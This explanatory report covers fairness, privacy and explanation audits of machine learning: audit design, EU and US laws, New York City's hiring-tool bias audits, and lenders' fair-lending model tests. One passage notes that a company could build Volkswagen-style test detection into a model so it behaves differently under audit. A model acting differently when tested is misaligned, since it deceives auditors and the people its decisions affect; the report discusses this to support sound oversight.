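# Audits and laws that enforce fairness, privacy and explanation in machine learning

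## What an audit is and which laws require fairness, privacy or explanation

Machine learning systems are computer programs that derive their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A bank, for instance, can train a model on past loans and their repayment records, then use it to score new applicants. Employers use such systems to rank candidates, public agencies to decide who gets help, and online platforms to choose what each user sees.

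These decisions affect people's income, housing and reputation, so legislators in Europe and the United States have regulated them. Fairness rules limit differences in how a system treats groups such as men and women. Privacy rules govern what personal data an organisation may collect, train a model on or disclose. Explanation rules entitle people to learn why a decision went against them.

An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets a stated criterion, such as a requirement for fairness, privacy or explanation, and it ends in a recorded finding. Authorities also rely on complaints, lawsuits and inspections, and many laws that apply to machine learning require no audit.

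### The four parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", usually of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. This definition covers a criterion, evidence and an independent judge. An audit's fourth part, a consequence, has to come from a statute, a contract or public pressure.

An audit's criterion can be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a voluntary ethical principle, according to Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. They add that these categories overlap, because an auditor usually needs technical tests to establish legal compliance. For example, if a statute forbids a bank to discriminate by sex, the auditor's evidence is likely to be a count of approvals among men and women.

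An auditor needs good reason to trust the evidence. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, cars ran differently under test than on the road, and Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a company could build the same deception into a machine learning model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI agents, therefore grades evidence by whether the audited organisation, its supplier or its host could have altered it without detection. Unaltered evidence can still be incomplete. For example, a digital signature can prove that nobody changed a recording, even if the recording stops halfway through a system's response.

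The same protocol grades auditors by their independence. At the lowest level, an organisation reviews itself. At the second, the review is done by another team that reports to the same managers. At the third, the organisation pays a separate organisation to audit it, as in most third-party algorithm audits today. At the highest level, somebody other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends several safeguards to keep the client's payments from influencing the auditor. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between industry and auditing would wait out a cooling-off period.

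Independence can also fail for technical reasons. An AI system that audits another may share components with it, so that both tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes this problem using the probability p that the audited system misses a fault, the probability q that the auditor misses it, and the correlation ρ between their misses. By the standard formula for two correlated yes-or-no events, both miss the fault with probability pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)). If each misses one fault in ten, both miss one in a hundred when their misses are uncorrelated and 5.5 in a hundred when the correlation is 0.5.

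Many so-called audits lack a judge in this sense. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems and not just their components, found that most had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete a set training course in quality management. The review covers one part of the literature, so its proportions may not hold for audits of hiring or lending tools.

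### Who does the checking

In an internal audit, the organisation that makes or uses a system has its own staff check it. The staff know the system and can usually see all of it, but their employer has an interest in the result. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the maker and the user checks the system, though one of them often pays for the audit.

Supervision is routine inspection by a regulator, which can begin without a complaint or suspicion. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, is an example. It puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of two main groups of systems: those that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may inspect premises, order a company to give access to its systems and appoint outside auditors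 to help. It can use its powers on its own initiative before opening any formal investigation, and can impose fines if it finds a breach.

Researchers and journalists investigate without such powers. *Can AI be Auditable?* cites ProPublica, a US news organisation that examined a score courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 it obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and compared them with later criminal records. Nobody had commissioned the work, and the company that made the score did not control it. But ProPublica could not compel anyone to hand over the model or act on the result.

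### How much the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, for example by submitting a thousand invented job applications and noting which ones the tool shortlists. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, for example to look for a signal that tracks applicants' sex even though the form doesn't ask for it.

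There are levels of access in between. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, start with the output alone, such as "reject". The next level adds the raw numerical score behind that output. Further levels add the values inside the model's hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer closest to the output and working back.

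Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues cite some who regard black-box access as a necessary minimum, others who consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit, and others who think the answer depends on the question under study. Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal information. The worry has some basis, since even with only ordinary query access, outsiders have inferred characteristics of a model and extracted some of its training data.

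Cryptography may ease part of this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues apply the method to audits. The company and the auditor agree on a calculation C, a public input x and a public output y, and the company then proves that it holds a secret w for which C(x, w) = y. If w stands for the model's parameters, the auditor can confirm that an approved model produced a particular result without seeing the model. The proof covers only the computation, so the auditor must still judge whether that computation satisfies the law.

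Fairness audits also require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Organisations often do not hold data on ethnicity or health, and European data protection law restricts its use. The AI Omnibus allows organisations to process such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Most organisations are permitted but not required to do this, but other provisions require the makers of "high-risk" systems to look for bias. The EU AI Act uses this term for AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and for safety components of regulated products.

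### Whom the law binds, and what counts as discrimination

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as an organization or person that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, and a hospital that uses it to rank nurses' CVs is a deployer. The distinction matters for audits because the provider normally controls the model, while the deployer holds the records of what happened to real applicants. Colorado's law makes a similar distinction but calls the provider a developer.

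A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, religion or disability. US law recognises two main ways of discriminating:

- Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender's model that deducts points from an applicant for being a woman is an example.
- Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. An example is a hiring tool that favours people who live near the office and so screens out more Black applicants, although distance has no bearing on the job.

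European law has a comparable pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different evidence. An auditor looking for disparate treatment can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the answer changes. A similar test for race would miss the problem with the hiring tool, which gives identical answers to a Black and a white applicant at the same address. To detect disparate impact, the auditor has to compare outcomes across many people.

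Even a large difference in outcomes does not prove a violation. In a US employment case, the person suing must first show that a practice has a disparate impact, and statistics can be enough for this step. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

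### The main laws in December 2026

Eight laws or groups of laws supply most of the legal demands on these systems.

| Instrument | Property required | Who checks | Outside audit compulsory? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Lawful and fair use of personal data; information about the logic of certain automated decisions | National data protection authorities; courts | No | 25 May 2018; the pending Data Omnibus would amend it |
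| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Checks on data and bias, documentation, human oversight; explanation of some decisions | Mostly the provider itself; an outside body for some systems; public authorities | Only for some biometric systems and some regulated products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Digital Services Act, EU | Assessment and reduction of risks to fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination | Independent auditors; European Commission | Yes, yearly, for very large platforms and search engines | Late August 2023 for the first such platforms |
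| US credit law (Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Fair Credit Reporting Act) | No discrimination in lending; notices and reasons after a refusal | Federal regulators; courts | No | In force since the 1970s |
| US employment law (chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act) | No disparate treatment and no unjustified disparate impact at work | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; courts | No | July 1965 |
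| New York City Local Law 144 | Published bias figures for automated hiring tools; notice to candidates | Independent auditor; the city's consumer and worker protection department | Yes, within the year before use | 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of data, human review | State attorney general | No | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |
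| California rules on automated decisions | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | California Privacy Protection Agency; state attorney general | No | 1 January 2027 |

Only New York City's law and the Digital Services Act require an outside audit of every organisation within the scope given in the table. The EU AI Act relies mainly on providers' own assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of systems in seven of the Act's eight listed areas to assess themselves, without any outside body. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers may do this only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards.

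Several of the dates have moved or could still move. The AI Omnibus came about partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the resulting changes. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the date for both Colorado and California. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by the same day, but in late October they were still an interim draft. Crenshaw (2026) objected to that draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants at least twelve months to comply. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay the Colorado law, according to Davis Wright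 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Where a gap can open between the law and the test

To enforce one of these laws through an audit, people have to turn a legal term such as "fair" into something measurable, then impose consequences based on the result. Either step can fail to match what the law requires.

The dispute over ProPublica's findings shows that an audit's result can depend on how it measures fairness. ProPublica looked at defendants who had not gone on to reoffend and found that the score had wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that made the score replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. These statements can both be true of the same system. In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend,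 as do 30 of the 100 in group B. In each group, 60% of people marked "high risk" and 20% of those marked "low risk" reoffend. For these figures to hold, the score must mark 75 people in group A as high risk but only 25 in group B. It therefore wrongly marks 30 of the 50 people in group A who never reoffend (60%), compared with 10 of the 70 in group B (about 14%). The groups are treated equally if an auditor compares reoffending rates among people with the same label, but very differently if the auditor compares how often people who never reoffend are marked high risk, and the word "fair" does not determine which measure is right.

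New York City's law requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit but sets no result at which they must stop using the tool, so even a sound audit may not lead to any change. In Colorado, the attorney general can sue a company for failing to give a required explanation, but the new law doesn't require anyone to measure how the system treats different groups.

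## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require companies to have their hiring software audited for bias. The City Council had passed the requirement, Local Law 144, by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021. Fortune (2021) quoted a critic who thought the bill was already watered down and required little more of employers than US civil rights law did. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote two drafts of the rules before deciding in April 2023 what an auditor has to calculate.

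### Duties, coverage and penalties

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its accompanying rules allow an employer or employment agency to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that a tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

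Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on how the employer uses it. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The employer must rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement. The law therefore applies if a company bases 51% of a decision on a CV score and 49% on an interview, but not if it weights them equally and never lets the score overrule the interviewer. The rules also define a candidate as somebody who has applied for a specific position, which excludes software that searches for people to invite to apply.

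The vendor that built the tool has no duties under this law, although it often holds the data. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The vendor may still arrange the audit. In one example in the rules, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor passes data from several employers to the auditor.

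The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calculates that the fines for one tool could therefore reach about $547,500 a year. Failing to notify a candidate is a further violation. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the people who carry out these audits, was unsure whether the fines would multiply with the number of candidates.

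All these penalties are for a missing audit, summary or notice, and they apply even if the tool selects all groups at the same rate. The law sets no limit on the disparity an audit may find, so an employer whose audit shows that its tool selects men three times as often as women complies once it has published the figures and notified candidates. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but other agencies enforce it.

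### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

The calculation starts from the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor repeats this for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

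Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it.

The women's ratio in the example is 0.8, exactly at the threshold, but 200 applicants are too few to estimate it precisely. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where 0.8 becomes −0.223. For each group, the auditor divides the share not selected by the number selected. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two results, √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50), or about 0.158. The 95% interval is −0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.158, which is about 0.59 to 1.09 when converted back from logarithms. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that strongly favours men and with one that slightly favours women. With 1,000 applicants in each group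 and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.88.

The city's rules do not require a confidence interval, though impact ratios become less reliable as groups get smaller. In one of the rules' sample tables, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, provided the summary gives a reason along with the group's size and selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often used this exemption for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants.

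Some tools give every applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The rules give the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio for women overall is 0.82, but only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 0.33.

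Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers rarely use the median score as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. Unlike error-rate measures of fairness, neither ratio compares how often the tool is wrong about each group.

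### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. New York's rules require the auditor to leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. US lending regulators instead estimate missing race data from names and addresses.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change a group's impact ratio. If there are x such applicants, the group's selection rate is lowest when all x belong to it and the tool rejected them, which gives selected/(applicants + x). The rate is highest when all x belong to it and the tool selected them, which gives (selected + x)/(applicants + x). Dividing both rates by that of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio, if the other groups' rates stay the same.

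The table applies this to a group with 200 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 80. Another 100 applicants belong to unknown groups, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. The last two rows use the milder assumption that this group makes up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, 40%, or 40 people.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
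|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 80/200 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All in this group, none selected | 80/300 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All in this group, all selected | 180/300 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 40 in this group, none selected | 80/240 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 40 in this group, all selected | 120/240 = 0.50 | 1.00 |

The published 0.80 could thus stand for anything between 0.53 and 1.2. (A value above 1 means that this group would itself be the most selected, and the city's formula would then make its rate the new denominator.)

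An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer's records should show how many applicants of unknown race advanced. If 40 of the 100 advanced, the ratio must lie between 0.62 and 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate selection rates for people whose group is unknown and publish such bounds, but Local Law 144 doesn't require them to do either.

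### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Two of the six were from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Some employers had overwritten an earlier audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

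In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none in comparisons of all men with all women.

That figure is less serious than it sounds, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the ratios in the smaller set of reports behind *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one that low. The ratios in a real audit are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the two studies are compatible. It also means that one low ratio, especially for a small group, is weak evidence against a tool.

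In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being examined, which the researchers say is unlikely in practice. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

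Other audits used data that had little to do with the employer. The rules call for historical data (records from actual use of the tool) but allow test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term they do not define. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit showed nothing about the tool. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

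Historical data can also mislead because the rules let employers pool it. An employer that has used a tool may rely on an audit that includes other companies' applicants if it contributed its own records, and the rules set no minimum share. An employer that has never used the tool need not contribute any. A company whose 200 applicants show a ratio of 0.5 could therefore post a reassuring figure based on 20,000 people, nearly all of whom applied elsewhere. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules may well permit this, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell from the report what JetBlue's own results were.

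Fifty-four percent of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the basic formula and divides by the highest rate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### Why so few employers published anything

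*Null Compliance* had already shown that these reports were rare. In the months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool carries too little weight in the decision to be covered. It may never have heard of the law, or may have sent its notices by e-mail. It may also have had an audit done but withheld the results for fear of a lawsuit. All of these cases look the same on the website, so an outsider who finds no sign of compliance cannot establish a violation. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Two employers could also use the same software and have different duties, because one gives the score more weight.

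An employer required to publish its audit results may still have reason not to, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fines. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to withhold them, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

Between July and December 2023, researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law for the paper *Auditing Work*. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. The department says it changed that definition after the first draft to give it "greater focus", but widened the definition of machine learning in the final version.

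Auditors also said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who could legitimately call themselves an auditor. Some wanted to help clients make their tools fairer, though the law requires them only to produce a report. The interviews are limited as evidence because several auditors with published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules.

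### Enforcement by the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor of public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

The reviewers made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The two complaints are therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also cannot easily complain about a tool they have not been told about.

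The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under this law. The 17 violations are unproven, but such a large difference suggests that the department was not checking the substance of the audits. It had a written procedure for such checks and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help, but used neither in these reviews.

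The department chose the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Neither set of reviewers could therefore have found an employer that used a tool but published no audit.

Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, had already told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its policy as an "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, the department again pointed to its limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and more use of outside expertise. But Timko and Schmidt report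 that it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

*Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints and says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's reviewers held that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it. On their reading, the department could enforce the law more actively without a new statute.

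A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026 with a reputation for aggressive enforcement from his years at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. His department's early cases concerned delivery workers' pay and illegal fees charged by employment agencies. Gibson Dunn's April review of them, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), mentions none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was warning of possible enforcement and advising companies to list their automated hiring tools, since the department now had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It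 is unclear whether the department has fined anybody under Local Law 144.

The Council has started looking for other remedies. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office within the department to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

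### Does publication do the work of a pass mark?

The law's supporters could reply that it was meant to let applicants avoid employers with poor results and to make vendors improve their products before the figures appeared online, not to ban tools. A fixed pass mark would also fail some fair tools by chance. If 100 men and 100 women apply and a tool selects half of all applicants without regard to sex, the impact ratio of the group selected less often will fall below 0.8 about one time in nine. A fixed mark would also encourage employers to search for whatever dataset gives them a passing figure.

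Without the law's publication requirement, researchers would probably not have had 116 audits to examine, and nobody outside the companies would know how much demographic data is missing.

But this knowledge has mainly reached researchers who could spend hundreds of hours on it. Job seekers can act on an audit only if they find it, and most employers in the student survey had posted none. Those who did find a report often could not tell whether its figures described the employer they were applying to. Walking away from a job is also hard. The law gives applicants no right to a human reviewer instead, and they cannot know whether that person would be less biased.

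No study cited here compared hiring outcomes before and after the law, so it is unclear whether hiring in New York has become fairer or less fair. *Null Compliance* argues that employers' discretion makes such a comparison impossible. There is strong evidence, however, that publication, as the city has organised it, does not inform the people it was meant to protect. A central register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would make audits easier to find, but it would not reveal the tools that employers consider exempt unless employers had to declare those too.

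Connecticut has drawn on New York's law for its own rules on hiring tools. The rules, due to take effect in October 2027, require notice to applicants and employees but no bias audit, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers will still have a reason to test their tools, because courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims.

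## How US regulators examine lenders' models for discrimination

US lenders tested their models for discrimination decades before New York City regulated hiring tools, though they rarely show the results to outsiders. They test mainly because federal examiners inspect them routinely, even when no customer has complained. In 2026 the main federal regulator withdrew part of the legal rule on which those tests are based.

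### Two statutes and a power to inspect

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in selling, renting and advertising homes, and in mortgage lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in all credit, including credit cards and business loans, on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the refusal. The Act applies to lenders but not to companies that only sell credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over the Act's detailed rules, called Regulation B, from the Federal Reserve in 2011.

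In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission acts almost entirely on complaints. Complaints are a poor way to detect discrimination by a model, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how the model treated anyone else. Financial regulators also supervise banks, so they don't have to wait for a complaint. Their examiners visit a bank, look for evidence of discrimination and tell the bank to correct weaknesses in its own checks. If the bank doesn't, the regulator can begin formal enforcement.

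Examiners and banks keep this work confidential, so outsiders long knew little about it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of it, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. The researchers recruited largely through their own contacts and spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Interviewees may also have described their employers' programmes favourably. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the tests work than of how common each practice is.

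### How a lender tests a model

A lender first rates the model's risk. The more directly a model affects customers, the higher the rating, so a model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the most thorough testing.

Staff then review the model's input variables to prevent disparate treatment. They exclude race and other protected characteristics, and look for proxies, which are variables that stand in for them. They judge whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and measure how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists. A lender might put an applicant's neighbourhood on the red list, which bars it from models, and past missed payments on the green one. Yellow variables need further analysis. Reviewing variables one at a time can still miss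 several that look harmless but together reveal an applicant's race.

Outside mortgage lending, a lender usually doesn't know its applicants' race. Most lenders in the study estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method combines census figures on the racial mix of people with a given surname and on where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of that product over all races

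Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4)/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.8. The lender can count this person as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one when it calculates approval rates.

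The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Even if that holds, the estimates can distort the measured gap in either direction. A Black applicant in a mostly white suburb counts largely as white. If such applicants are richer than other Black applicants and are approved more often, the gap tends to look too wide. If a lender treats Black and white neighbours differently, the gap looks too narrow because the method partly mixes the two groups.

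A CFPB white paper indicated that lenders could use the method, and many took this as permission. Black and colleagues argue that the white paper also gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race, though they may ask. A lender that collects this data must by law test it for discrimination. Disability data is even harder to get. One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex and took little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied.

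For the riskiest models, the lender next tests for disparate impact. Many lenders use the impact ratio, the measure used in New York's hiring audits. Others use the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.5. At a large lender, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so testers also ask whether it is big enough to matter.

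No regulator had told lenders which test to use, and one lawyer's institution used a very different one. It compared the default rates a model predicted for each group with that group's past default rates, and rated the model low risk if it did not widen the past gap between groups. Suppose 10% of white borrowers and 15% of Black borrowers defaulted in the past, and a new model predicts the same rates. The model would pass this test, but it might approve Black applicants so much less often than white applicants that another lender would find a disparate impact.

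### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B set a test much like the one in employment law. A practice with a disparate impact was allowed only if it met a legitimate business need and no less disparate method could reasonably meet that need as well. For a model, this meant looking for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that predicts about as accurately with a smaller gap between groups.

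In an invented example, a lender tests two models on 2,000 past borrowers, half of them Black and half white. Of these borrowers, 1,500 repaid and the rest defaulted. A model is right when it approves a borrower who repaid or rejects one who defaulted.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers approved, of 1,000 | 800 | 760 |
| Black borrowers approved, of 1,000 | 560 | 646 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
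| Borrowers judged correctly, of 2,000 | 1,680 | 1,650 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Approved borrowers who defaulted | 90 | 128 |

Model B narrows the gap considerably but is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than Model A. A lender that tolerates a loss of at most one point keeps Model A and records that it found no viable alternative. A lender that tolerates two points would count Model B as viable, yet both lenders can truthfully tell an examiner that they searched for an alternative.

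The choice of performance measure also matters. Accuracy treats rejecting someone who would have repaid and approving someone who defaults as equal errors, but a lender usually loses more on the defaulter. Model B approves 38 more people who default and only 8 more who repay, so a lender that judges models by forecast profit could reject it even with a generous tolerance for lost accuracy. Black and colleagues found that firms used several measures, including accuracy, forecast dollar losses and statistics on how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers.

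The more thorough firms in the study built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1 to 2% of the best. Other firms were far less willing to lose performance. A vendor described modellers whose baseline scored 0.50 on one measure of performance and who rejected alternatives that scored 0.49 and 0.48. The former regulator said that several companies accepted no loss.

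Sampling error alone makes this hard to defend. An accuracy of 84% measured on 2,000 people has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a difference of a few hundredths of a point is well within sampling error. The vendor also pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

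Most lenders searched for alternative models with an older method called drop-one analysis. They removed one variable, retrained the model, measured accuracy and disparity again, then put the variable back and removed the next. With 50 variables, this produces 50 alternatives out of more than a quadrillion possible subsets. The method can work for a small model in which one variable causes most of the disparity. In a complex model, other variables often contain the same information, so dropping one changes little. Participants widely regarded drop-one as inadequate for newer models, but many of their firms used nothing else.

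### Why lenders tested, and why they often stopped short

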